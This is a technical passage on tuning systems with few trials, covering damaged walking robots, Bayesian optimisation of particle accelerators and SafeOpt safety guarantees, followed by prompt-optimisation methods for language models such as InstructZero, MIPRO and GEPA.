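When damage made the robot flip over, the software could make much larger errors, reporting that the robot had travelled several metres forwards or backwards. The researchers therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. The software also sometimes reported distances that were far too low, but this did little harm because the search moved on to another gait. A reading that is far too high is worse because it could satisfy the stopping rule and leave the robot with a gait that turns it over.

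The timings leave out some costs that matter outside a laboratory. They have no entry for returning the robot to its starting place. If that took a person 30 seconds, 20 trials would take nearly 13 minutes. Breakdowns can cost even more. The average cost of a trial is roughly

$$c = c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{reset}} + p\,c_{\text{failure}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the trial breaks something. Suppose one trial in a hundred breaks a part that takes two hours to replace. Spread over all the trials, the repairs add 72 seconds to each, nine times the length of the trial itself.

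Such breakdowns are common on complex robots. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues quote a team from a 2015 robotics competition whose Atlas humanoid ran for "hours or, at most, days" between failures. They also warn that too many trials may damage a robot further.

How much a search wears the hardware depends on which candidates it tries. When Cully and colleagues ran standard Bayesian optimisation on their robotic arm, without a repertoire, it often made the arm hit itself. One collision was unlikely to break the arm, but hundreds could wear out its gearboxes, because each motor kept pushing until it detected that it could not move. The researchers therefore simulated every posture first, with the damage included, and gave colliding postures a low score without running them. An operator who had not diagnosed the damage could not run this check. Searches that used the repertoire did not need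 it, since every stored posture had avoided collisions on the simulated intact arm.

Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. A five-second trial is long enough to measure a gait's speed, but not to find out whether the gait overheats a motor after an hour. Ten hour-long trials take more than a working day.

### Retuning particle accelerators

Particle accelerators pose a similar adaptation problem, but with different trial costs. An accelerator steers and focuses a beam of charged particles with magnets and speeds it up with electric fields. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons good settings stop working at a linear accelerator in Los Alamos. Temperatures fluctuate, parts wear out or get replaced, and the magnets show *hysteresis*, which means their fields depend partly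 on earlier settings.

Staff at TRIUMF, a Canadian laboratory, must also retune their accelerator whenever an experiment needs a different kind of ion. Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, compared two methods on a section with eight focusing magnets and six steerers, which correct the beam's direction. The first method used Bayesian optimisation to adjust all fourteen settings. The second used a physics model to calculate the focusing settings within seconds, and Bayesian optimisation to adjust only the steerers. The researchers ran each method six times with each of three beams. The table gives the average number of trials before the search settled and the average share of the beam that got through.

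| Beam | Trials, all 14 settings | Beam transmitted | Trials, steerers only | Beam transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 139 | 80.3% | 25 | 94.6% |
| Helium | 174 | 4.7% | 29 | 98.5% |
| Lithium | 120 | 90.7% | 28 | 94.7% |

Much like the hexapod's repertoire, the physics model greatly narrows the search before any trial. The methods also differ in more than the number of settings. The larger search kept changing the focusing magnets, so hysteresis disturbed its results. The model-based method avoids this by clearing the magnets' leftover magnetism, which takes about two minutes and would have been impractical before every trial. Resetting an accelerator can therefore take time too, even though nothing has to be carried back to a starting line.

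A good physics model isn't always available. At SuperKEKB, a Japanese collider, no simulation accurately reproduces how the beam enters the storage ring. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, used Bayesian optimisation there to tune only three settings, without prior data. Each run had 10 random trials and 30 that the surrogate chose. A trial took 40 to 60 seconds, and its score was the median of 30 readings. In test operations in late 2024, the tool raised injection efficiency, the share of the incoming beam that the ring captures, by 32% at best.

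Leon and colleagues tuned seven settings of the accelerator at Los Alamos while it was running. Their tuning runs lasted 200 trials. Bayesian optimisation chose the first 50, and a local method chose the rest. The machine had three seconds to settle after each change. Beam losses fell by about a quarter.

These searches used many more trials than a damaged robot could carry out. The instruments return a score within a minute, and the beam is already running, so each trial adds little cost. But time on the machine is scarce, so Leon and colleagues could run each version of their method only once, and Hassan and colleagues stopped some runs early. Their results show that the methods can work on a real accelerator, but small differences between versions may be due to chance.

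### What ten successful trials cannot show

A trial is *valid* if its score predicts performance over the whole mission. For the hexapod, a trial is five seconds of walking on a laboratory floor. It measures how fast the robot walks there, but gives much less information about how often the robot will fall.

Suppose a gait fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that $n$ successes leave open at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability drops to 5%:

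$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successful trials, with no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten successes are therefore consistent with a gait that fails about one time in four. Bayesian optimisation usually provides even less evidence about each gait, because its ten trials tend to test ten different gaits. It may have tried the gait it selects only once, and from that trial alone the operator can rule out almost no failure rates.

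The remedy is to repeat the chosen gait. At eight seconds per trial, 59 repetitions take about eight minutes and 299 take about 40, not counting resets. This can take far longer than the search did. Even if the failure rate per trial is low, the risk accumulates over a long mission. A ten-minute walk contains 120 five-second periods, so a robot with a 1% chance of falling in each has only a 30% chance of finishing without a fall.

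A short search can easily miss rare failures. In Zhang's simulated benchmark, 0.30% of the Gaussian process method's trials ended early because the movement became unstable. A search of nine trials has less than a 3% chance of including such a failure. Zhang kept these trials in the results and did not rerun them; discarding them would have made the method look more reliable than it was.

Repeated trials reduce uncertainty only about the conditions they are run in. Even 299 successful walks on a flat floor would not show how the gait performs on gravel. If the mission includes several kinds of ground, the operator has to test the gait on each, or at least on those most likely to cause a fall. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so it does not apply if a joint loosens as the robot walks.

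Noise can make a score misleading even when the conditions match. In a simulation of the Los Alamos accelerator, Leon and colleagues added measurement errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points and compared three versions of Bayesian optimisation with Nelder–Mead, an older method that has no model of noise. Nelder–Mead appeared to find the best settings because it had followed readings that were favourable by chance. When the researchers evaluated the final settings without measurement noise, Nelder–Mead came third of four.

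A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Hassan and colleagues note that their software does not monitor fluctuations in the ion source, so a weaker source could look like a worse steering setting. The Los Alamos researchers checked whether beam losses had fallen simply because less beam was passing through the machine. They measured the current at the end of the line in five of the six runs, and it generally stayed within about 2% of its starting value.

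### When conditions change during the search

A standard Gaussian process does not discount trial results as they age. This is usually reasonable for a search that lasts one minute. At SuperKEKB, one run takes 27 to 40 minutes, and operators may repeat it up to three times. The best settings there change unpredictably over a few hours, so a long search can take nearly as long as its results remain useful. Reusing settings that worked before has also often failed.

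Drift also makes it harder to tell whether a search has helped, because the score might have risen anyway. Kato and Mitsuka measured how much injection efficiency varied over half an hour when nobody was tuning the machine. They used this variation to set conservative thresholds, crediting the search only with improvements above 7.9% in one ring and 10.0% in the other.

Leon and colleagues studied drift by simulating an accelerator in which 88 settings outside the search's control kept changing. They gave recent results more weight and gradually reduced how far Bayesian optimisation could move at each trial. They also tested *extremum seeking*, a local method that never stops adjusting the settings. It makes each setting $x_i$ oscillate at its own frequency $\omega_i$:

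$$\frac{dx_i}{d\tau} = \sqrt{2\alpha\omega_i}\,\cos(\omega_i\tau + \kappa J)$$

Here $J$ is the measured quantity to reduce, $\tau$ is the method's internal time, and $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. If $J$ does not change, the setting swings back and forth around the same value. If moving one way raises $J$, the term $\kappa J$ makes the setting reverse sooner. If moving that way lowers $J$, the setting reverses later and so travels further. Over many swings, the setting drifts towards values that give a lower $J$. The method keeps no record of old results, so they cannot bias its later moves.

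The table shows the share of particles that reached the end of the accelerator when the outside settings drifted in cycles.

| Method | Average | Lowest 1% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Settings left unchanged | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Bayesian optimisation with limited steps | 80.7% | 75.1% |
| Extremum seeking | 81.7% | 69.8% |
| Bayesian optimisation, then extremum seeking | 81.7% | 75.1% |

Extremum seeking tracked the drift well but first moved in the wrong direction. Using Bayesian optimisation for the first 40 trials avoided the early drop, because the surrogate already contained information from simulations. A damaged robot rarely has enough trials for this combination, but it can still retest the best gait it has found before deploying it, to check whether the original score is out of date.

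### A safe choice does not make the search safe

A fallback, like Zhang's limit on deformation, protects only the final choice, and much can go wrong in the trials before it. In live tests at Los Alamos, Leon and colleagues ran their method six times, each time starting with a different combination of simulated and historical data. When the surrogate used three months of old data, beam losses peaked at 23% above their starting level during the Bayesian part of the search. When it used only the past week's data or mainly simulations, the peaks were 5 or 6% above. By the last 20 trials, all six runs had similar losses, between 74 and 76% of the starting level.

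For the accelerators, engineers limit what the search can do:

- Every setting has a fixed minimum and maximum.
- A setting can change only by a small amount at a time. At SuperKEKB, the software divides a large change into many small ones, because abrupt changes can force the machine to dump its beam.
- A separate protection system watches for faults. At TRIUMF, it blocks the beam near its source if something goes wrong, and the search software cannot override it. An operator can also stop the search at any time.

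A softer version of the step limit, called *proximal biasing*, reduces the acquisition score of distant candidates:

$$\tilde{a}(x) = a(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_{t-1}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}\right)$$

where $a(x)$ is the original score, $x_{t-1}$ is the previous candidate and $\sigma_p$ sets how strongly the search prefers to stay close. In the Los Alamos simulation without drift, this version found settings that let 83.0% of particles through, compared with 81.6% for unrestricted Bayesian optimisation. A strict step limit reached 82.3%. Restricting the search therefore did not make the result worse in this case, probably because the starting settings were already fairly good. If the only good settings lay far away, small steps could prevent the search from finding them.

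Small steps are not necessarily safe. Kato and Mitsuka rely on experience that, when the beam is stable, no sudden loss occurs close to the current settings. The same may not be true for a robot standing near the edge of a table. Step limits also provide no way to predict which candidates are dangerous.

### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from at least one candidate that the operator knows is safe. It uses a Gaussian process to predict how safe other candidates are, and tests only those that are safe enough even on a pessimistic estimate.

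Let $h$ be the lowest acceptable score. Before trial $t$, the Gaussian process gives each candidate a lower and an upper confidence bound:

$$\ell_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

The factor $\beta_t$ sets how conservative the bounds are. As *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes, SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a candidate's interval never widens.

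The original version makes one more assumption, that the score cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance between candidates. If $d(x, x')$ is the distance between two candidates, the safe set becomes

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x, x') \geq h\right\}$$

A new candidate $x'$ joins the set if it is close enough to a safe one that its worst-case score is at least $h$.

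SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of candidate within the safe set. A *maximiser* might be the best safe candidate, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any safe candidate. An *expander* might enlarge the safe set, because if a trial of it returned its upper bound, at least one further candidate would become safe. SafeOpt tests the maximiser or expander with the widest confidence interval.

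Suppose a walking robot's safety score is the number of degrees it could still tilt before falling, and the operator wants at least 5. The current gait's score has a lower bound of 11, and $L$ is 20 degrees per unit of distance. Every gait within 0.3 of the current one is safe to test, since $11 - 20 \times 0.3 = 5$. If a trial at that distance gives a lower bound of 9, the safe set grows to include every gait within 0.2 of the one just tested. The search moves outwards by repeating this step.

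*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied a modified version of the SafeOpt algorithm to a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The algorithm started with a controller that flew safely but poorly, and searched for better settings. It counted a controller as safe if its performance stayed above a minimum, so one score measured both quality and safety.

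A single score is often not enough, because a fast gait could also be the one most likely to tip a robot over. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) therefore uses one function to model performance and a separate function for each safety requirement. The robot tests a candidate only if these models predict that it will meet every requirement.

### When the safety guarantee fails

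SafeOpt's guarantee holds with high probability if its assumptions are correct. In the walking example, suppose the designers set $L$ to 20 when the true value is 40. A gait at a distance of 0.3 could then score $11 - 40 \times 0.3 = -1$, and the robot would fall during a trial that the software had classed as safe.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants leave out $L$ and rely on the Gaussian process bounds alone. Which gaits count as safe then depends on the kernel. Suppose the current gait scores exactly 11, the prior mean is 5, the prior standard deviation is 4, and the bounds lie two standard deviations from the mean. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, a gait 0.3 away has a lower bound of 8.4, so it passes. With the same measurement but a length scale of 0.2, its lower bound is −0.6, and it fails. A few trials may not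 be enough to tell which length scale is right.

According to the same paper, SafeOpt methods assume a suitable value of $\beta_t$ is available. If the bounds lie two standard deviations from the mean and the model is correct, a candidate whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Over 20 such trials, if they are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 37%. Bounds three standard deviations from the mean reduce that chance to 2.7%, but they also exclude more candidates and slow the search.

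Finding a safe starting point is a particular problem after damage. A quadrotor in a laboratory can begin with a controller that someone has already flown, and each run at Los Alamos began with seven measurements at settings known to be safe. But a robot that has just lost a leg may have no gait known to be safe, because its earlier measurements were taken before the damage. Standing still may be safe, but it reveals little about which walking gaits are safe. The damage can also make the robot's stability more sensitive to small changes in gait, so a value of $L$ from the intact robot may be too low.

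SafeOpt can also miss good candidates. It expands outwards from candidates already found to be safe, so it cannot cross a band of unsafe ones to reach a better group on the other side. GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses this by monitoring the system during each trial. If a new controller brings the system close to a state from which it might not recover, GoSafe switches to a backup controller already found to be safe. This lets it test candidates whose safety can't be established in advance, but the sensors and backup controller must respond quickly enough, which might not be possible when a robot is falling.

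Other variants allow more risk. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) argues that strict safety tests are inefficient when there are many parameters, and that in many applications a fair share of randomly chosen candidates would be safe. Its method admits a candidate if the upper bound of its safety score clears the threshold. This lets the search reach separate safe regions, but "safe" has a much weaker meaning here. If the upper bound is one standard deviation above the mean, a candidate that only just passes has a 16% chance of being safe under the model. The paper limits the total size of the violations over a search, which is useful if small violations are tolerable but would not protect a robot that a single fall could destroy.

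The cautious rule, which requires the lower bound to clear the threshold, is still in use. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes it for communication networks, where exploring new settings may worsen coverage in some areas. A brief loss of signal quality is easier to reverse than a broken leg, so a wrong estimate of the kernel would usually do less harm in a network.

### A checklist for physical systems

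These questions help to judge whether a particular system is suitable for adaptation by physical trials.

1. **How long does a complete trial take?** Include resets, measurement and the average cost of breakdowns, then multiply by the planned number of trials. The system must be able to stay out of normal service for that long.
2. **Does the instrument still work when a trial fails?** Compare it with independent measurements, including some from falls or other failures. Falsely high scores matter most.
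3. **Is the expected gain larger than the noise?** Measure the same candidate several times before the search. If its scores vary by as much as the expected improvement, each candidate needs repeated trials.
4. **Does a trial resemble the mission?** Check the ground, load and duration. List any failures that take longer to appear than a trial lasts, and test for them separately.
5. **How reliable must the final choice be?** Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 successful repetitions and no failures. A limit of 1% takes 299.
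6. **Will the conditions last longer than the search?** If not, use a method that tracks changes, or reduce the number of trials. Measure the incumbent again before deployment.
7. **What is the worst that one trial could do?** If the damage is easy to reverse, limits on settings and step sizes may be enough. If it is not, each candidate needs evidence of safety before the system runs it.
8. **Is there a safe starting point now?** Evidence from before the change may no longer apply. Without a candidate that is safe under the new conditions, SafeOpt has nowhere to begin.
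9. **Can something other than the search stop a bad trial?** An interlock, a backup controller or a person must be able to act before the harm occurs.

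## Adjusting a language model's prompt with few evaluations

An operator can test a new prompt on stored questions without risking hardware or showing an answer to a customer. This avoids many of the difficulties of physical trials, but each test still takes time and money, and the operator can test only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

A trial of a prompt usually means testing it on a set of questions and averaging the scores. Many papers instead count *runs*, where a run is one question answered and scored once, so a trial on 100 questions takes 100 runs.

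### What an operator can change

Without touching the model's weights, an operator can change:

- the instructions, such as "answer in one paragraph";
- the worked examples, which are sample questions with good answers;
- stored notes, such as corrections saved from earlier conversations, which software adds to later prompts;
- the retrieved documents, such as the help articles that a search engine finds for each question;
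- the choice of model.

Which of these to change depends on what went wrong. If a company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, correcting the help article removes the cause of the wrong answers. Rewording the instructions would help only if the new wording included the new period. If users want answers in a different form, new instructions or examples are the obvious first change to try.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) compared instructions with examples using Llama 3 8B, a small model that newer ones now outperform. On most of the seven tasks, choosing good examples raised accuracy more than rewriting the instructions. The clearest exception was a question-answering task with added rules, such as writing people's names in lower case and ending dates with "Peace!". The starting prompt scored 6% on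 this task. Better examples raised that to 10%, better instructions to 15%, and both together to 23%. New business rules probably resemble this exception, because a few examples rarely cover every condition.

### Why text is hard to search

A prompt is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Zhou and Ou (2026) point out in *BayesPO* that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible instructions of 20 tokens, compared with about $4 \times 10^{47}$ hexapod gaits, each of which is a list of 36 numbers.

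The lack of a natural measure of distance between prompts is a bigger problem than the number of possible prompts. Bayesian optimisation can search a large space if similar candidates perform alike, but prompts with similar wording may not. "Answer only from the articles" and "Answer not only from the articles" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, and two instructions with no words in common can have the same effect.

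Even a spelling difference can affect a prompt's score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues accidentally wrote "versicolour" instead of "versicolor" in a prompt for classifying irises, and kept the mistake as a second version of the task. After the same search for good examples, the correctly spelled prompt scored 94% and the misspelled one 59%.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, searched for irrelevant text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. Because the researchers searched for text that caused failures, the result shows how large an effect wording can have, but not how often such effects occur.

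Zhou and Ou's method changes one token at a time, because changing many together often made the prompt much worse. It uses gradients from inside the model to find candidate replacements, so it does not work with models available only through a company's interface. Starting from prompts that another program had written, it raised average accuracy over 24 small tasks from 60.0% to 63.2%. On some tasks, accuracy fell even as the prompt fitted the few training examples better.

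### A Gaussian process over encoded prompts

One way to create a distance between prompts is to search over numbers that a language model turns into text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InstructZero*, did this as follows:

1. The software chooses a list of ten numbers. A fixed random matrix expands it into a *soft prompt*, a set of numerical vectors that enter a language model in place of words.
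2. An open model called Vicuna receives the soft prompt and five worked examples, and writes an instruction in ordinary English.
3. ChatGPT follows the instruction on 20 questions, and the share of correct answers becomes the instruction's score.
4. A Gaussian process predicts the scores of other lists, and expected improvement selects the next 25 to try.

Two different lists can lead Vicuna to write almost the same instruction, so the distance between lists is a poor measure of similarity. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare the answers that the instructions produce. Their kernel is

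$$k(p_i, p_j) = \mathbf{l}_i^\top L^{-1} S L^{-1} \mathbf{l}_j$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are lists of numbers. The matrix $L$ holds the similarities between the lists tested so far, and $S$ holds the similarities between the answers their instructions produced. The vector $\mathbf{l}_i$ holds the similarity of $p_i$ to each tested list. For two tested lists, the formula gives exactly the similarity of their answers.

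The hexapod's kernel also compares behaviour, but simulation had already provided the leg contacts of every stored gait. InstructZero can find out what answers an instruction produces only by running it, so for untested lists it has to extrapolate from the numbers.

In one task, the goal was to name the stronger of two animals. The best instruction in the first round was to find the most dangerous animal in the zoo, and it scored 65%. After two more rounds, the best instruction described the task correctly and scored 100%. The five rounds that Chen and colleagues plotted used 125 instructions and 2,500 runs per task. On held-out questions, InstructZero matched or beat two alternatives on all 32 tasks. One alternative sampled the same number of soft prompts at random, so the Gaussian process did help.

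These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and tasks were simple. Scores from only 20 questions are also very noisy. If all 125 instructions had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would get 19 or more right.

### Choosing among combinations of instructions and examples

MIPRO, the method of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, avoids measuring distance between prompts. It prepares a fixed menu of parts and learns which ones work well:

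1. The software runs the starting prompt on training questions and saves successful runs as possible worked examples.
2. A language model writes several alternative instructions, with summaries of the data and the task to guide it.
3. A surrogate called a *tree-structured Parzen estimator* picks a combination of instructions and examples, and the software scores it on a small random batch of questions.
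4. At regular intervals, the software tests the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. The highest scorer in these full tests becomes the final prompt.

The estimator divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It then favours combinations with a high ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{rest}}(x)}$$

where each probability describes how common combination $x$ is in that group. Suppose there have been 20 trials and the best five form the good group. If an instruction appears in three of those five and in three of the other fifteen, its ratio is $0.6/0.2 = 3$. The estimator also gives untried options some probability from the start, so it does not ignore them. It needs no measure of similarity, but it can only choose from the menu. Nothing it learns from the trials leads to a better-written instruction.

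The table shows test accuracy for three of the tasks. For the evidence task, accuracy is the share of relevant documents found. Every method had the same budget on a given task, equivalent to 50 full trials on 500 questions (25,000 runs) for the first two tasks and 20 full trials for the third.

| Task | Starting prompt | Random search over examples | Estimator over examples | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
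| Logic puzzles with negation | 69.1% | 75.4% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Questions that need two articles | 36.1% | 45.8% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 39.0% |

The surrogate beat random search by a statistically significant margin only on the logic puzzles. Most of the improvement came from having good examples to choose from, just as random picks from the repertoire provided most of the hexapod's improvement.

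### Dropping weak prompts early

Choosing the best prompt from a list is a *best-arm identification* problem, in which the options are called arms, after the arms of slot machines. The aim is low simple regret, which means that the prompt finally chosen should perform nearly as well as the best one on the list, regardless of how the prompts tried along the way performed. This aim suits tests on stored questions.

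*Successive halving* is a simple method for this. It tests every prompt on a few questions, drops the worse half, and spends the saved runs on the rest:

| Round | Prompts left | New questions per prompt | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 160 |

This takes 640 runs. If scores carry over between rounds, each finalist is scored on 150 questions in total. Dividing the runs equally among the prompts would give each one 40 questions. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard deviation of the score is 3.7 percentage points with 150 questions and 7.2 with 40.

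A good prompt can be eliminated by an unlucky first round. On ten questions, a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% scores below a particular 60% prompt about one time in ten. It is eliminated only if about half of the other prompts score at least as high, which is much less likely. If all sixteen prompts are within a few points of each other, ten questions are too few to tell them apart, and the first round removes prompts almost at random. Losing the best prompt then lowers accuracy by a few points at most.

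Successive halving treats the prompts as unrelated, so it works even when wording doesn't predict performance well. But it can't use one prompt's results to estimate another's or to generate new prompts. It can complement the other methods, and MIPRO already does something similar by screening combinations on small batches before testing the best ones in full.

### Rewriting prompts from failed attempts

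The method that Agrawal and colleagues call GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses what went wrong in each attempt to write the next prompt. It works as follows:

1. The software divides the training questions into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool of those kept so far and runs it on a few questions from the feedback set. It records the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written comments, such as error messages.
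3. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt. If the system uses several prompts in sequence, it rewrites one of them.
4. The software runs the new prompt on the same few questions and discards it if the score has not improved.
5. If it has improved, the software scores the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, the prompt with the highest average validation score becomes the final one.

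In step 2, GEPA can pick a prompt that has a lower overall score but does best on some questions. Suppose prompt A answers 70% of the validation questions correctly and prompt B only 50%, but only B gets questions about refunds right. A search that always rewrites the prompt with the best overall score would never return to B. GEPA instead finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation question and removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every question. It then picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that score highest on more questions.

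Agrawal and colleagues credit this idea to Mouret and Clune, who also worked on the hexapod's repertoire. GEPA keeps the best prompts for each question, much as MAP-Elites keeps the fastest gait of each type. In a test on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule gained an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

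Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs. GRPO did better on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while a later version of MIPRO reached 58.7.

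Most of GEPA's runs went into validation. It found its best prompts after 79 to 737 runs, counting only those that supplied feedback. Complete trials, which test a prompt on the whole validation set, are fewer still. With a validation set of 300 questions, for example, the average budget of 3,936 runs would allow at most 13 complete trials, about as many as a damaged robot can run.

Prompts that GEPA developed using only Qwen3 8B also improved a different model. They raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An operator who has to change models may therefore be able to start from the old prompt.

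### What a written error report adds

A score on 20 questions has only 21 possible values, so it carries at most 4.4 bits of information. Even a score on 500 questions carries at most 9 bits. Neither score shows which answers were wrong or why. A comment such as "the answer gave a refund period of 30 days, but the current article says 14" identifies the error and suggests the correction.

Written records are especially useful when a system works in several steps, because a low final score doesn't show which step was at fault. One of GEPA's test systems answers a question by searching for articles twice. The starting prompt for the second search contained little more than an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. After reading failed attempts, the model added that the first search often finds only one of the relevant subjects, so the second should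 look for the missing one. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the second query should ask about the region.

The evidence for written feedback alone is weaker than it appears from GEPA's overall results. TextGrad and Trace, two older methods that also use written feedback, gained 6.1 and 3.3 points on GPT-4.1 Mini. The later version of MIPRO, which learns from scores, gained 5.6. GEPA lost about half its gain when it always rewrote the best prompt, so part of its advantage must come from how it chooses which prompt to rewrite.

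In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a case where a method that learns from scores did better than GEPA. GFlowPO trains a small language model to write prompts and reuses the results of earlier evaluations. On six text-classification tasks with small open models, it averaged 78.7%, compared with 75.2% for GEPA and 72.8% for a prompt with a few worked examples and no search. GEPA may have done worse because there is little to report about a classification error beyond the correct label. These figures compare final accuracy, not accuracy after a fixed number of runs, so they do not show which method is best for a small budget.

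Written feedback also has to be accurate. If an LLM judge writes the feedback, its mistakes can end up in the next prompt.

### The counterparts of the repertoire and the simulator

A language model's training helps narrow the search for a good prompt, much as MAP-Elites narrows the search for a robot's behavior. A model trained on a vast amount of text can write a dozen readable, relevant instructions on request, whereas almost all random sequences of tokens are useless. These methods can therefore search among a few dozen or a few hundred prompts instead of $10^{100}$.

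But a robot's repertoire also contains a predicted speed for every gait, while prompts have no predicted score. InstructZero's Gaussian process starts with the same expected score for every soft prompt, and MIPRO's estimator starts with every option equally likely. Their first trials are therefore uninformed, as the hexapod's were when Cully and colleagues removed the simulated speeds.

Running a prompt on stored questions tests the real model, so the results are free of the physics errors a simulator can introduce. The questions or their reference answers can still be out of date.

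### Searching for the worst case

Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, uses the search itself to prepare for changes in users' questions. Ordinary prompt optimisation maximises the average score on one set of questions. DRO-InstructZero, an extension of InstructZero, maximises the average under the least favourable mix of questions within a limited range:

$$\max_x \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\left[\text{score}(x, q)\right]$$

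Here $x$ is a prompt, $q$ is a question, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of mixes $Q$ close enough to the original.

Suppose 80% of customers ask about billing and 20% about a new product. Prompt A answers 90% of billing questions and 50% of product questions correctly. Prompt B answers 75% and 70% correctly. With the current mix, A scores 82% overall and B scores 74%. If product questions rose to 60%, A would drop to 66% and B to 72%. An ordinary search would choose A, while a worst-case search that allowed for this rise would choose B.

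This protects against a change in how common each kind of question is, but not against a product that no test question mentions or a new policy that makes the reference answers wrong. Li's software applies the idea to whole tasks. In each round, it takes two tasks, finds the weighting of them that looks worst for the current soft prompt, and uses that weighting to pick the next prompt.

The paper's main claims do not match its detailed results:

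| Task | Gain claimed in the abstract | Gain in the full results |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text formally | 61.3% to about 85–90% | 63% to 68% |
| Finding bugs in code | About 25 percentage points | 50% to 60% |

The abstract may refer to separate tests under shifted conditions, but the paper does not explain how Li constructed them, and the tables comparing search methods under shift are mostly empty. Across all 32 tasks, average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6% with the same number of evaluations as InstructZero. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on six, including a drop from 89% to 78% on antonyms. This is evidence of a modest average improvement on ordinary tests, but it does not establish that the prompts work better under distribution shift.

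The comparisons by Seegmiller and Preum do not settle the matter either, because they involved retrained models and not revised prompts.

### Fixing one task and breaking another

A revised prompt can fix the problem it was written for and cause new ones elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this with 30 cases in each of three tasks: extracting information in a strict data format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals. The table shows how many cases Qwen 2.5 7B passed with each version of the prompt.

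| Prompt | Extraction | Answers with citations | Following instructions | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Short reminder to follow instructions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| General rules added to the user's message | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| General advice that keeps each task's own rules | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The general rules fixed most of the extraction failures, but the number of acceptable answers with citations fell from 26 to 9. The original extraction prompt was also a weak starting point, because the model often put correct-looking data inside other text, which the strict format check rejected.

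The last two prompts have much better totals than the original, so a search that used the total as its score would select one of them, even though both made the answers with citations worse. With Llama 3 8B, the general rules instead raised the citation score from 19 to 22, although a difference of three cases out of 30 could easily be chance. An operator cannot assume that a prompt will have the same side effects on another model.

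Commey alone designed the prompts, cases and checks, used two small models, and ran each case once. The citation check tested for citation markers and expected words, not whether the sources supported the answers. The study cannot show how often such regressions occur in deployed systems, but the choice of 30 questions alone cannot explain a fall from 26 to 9.

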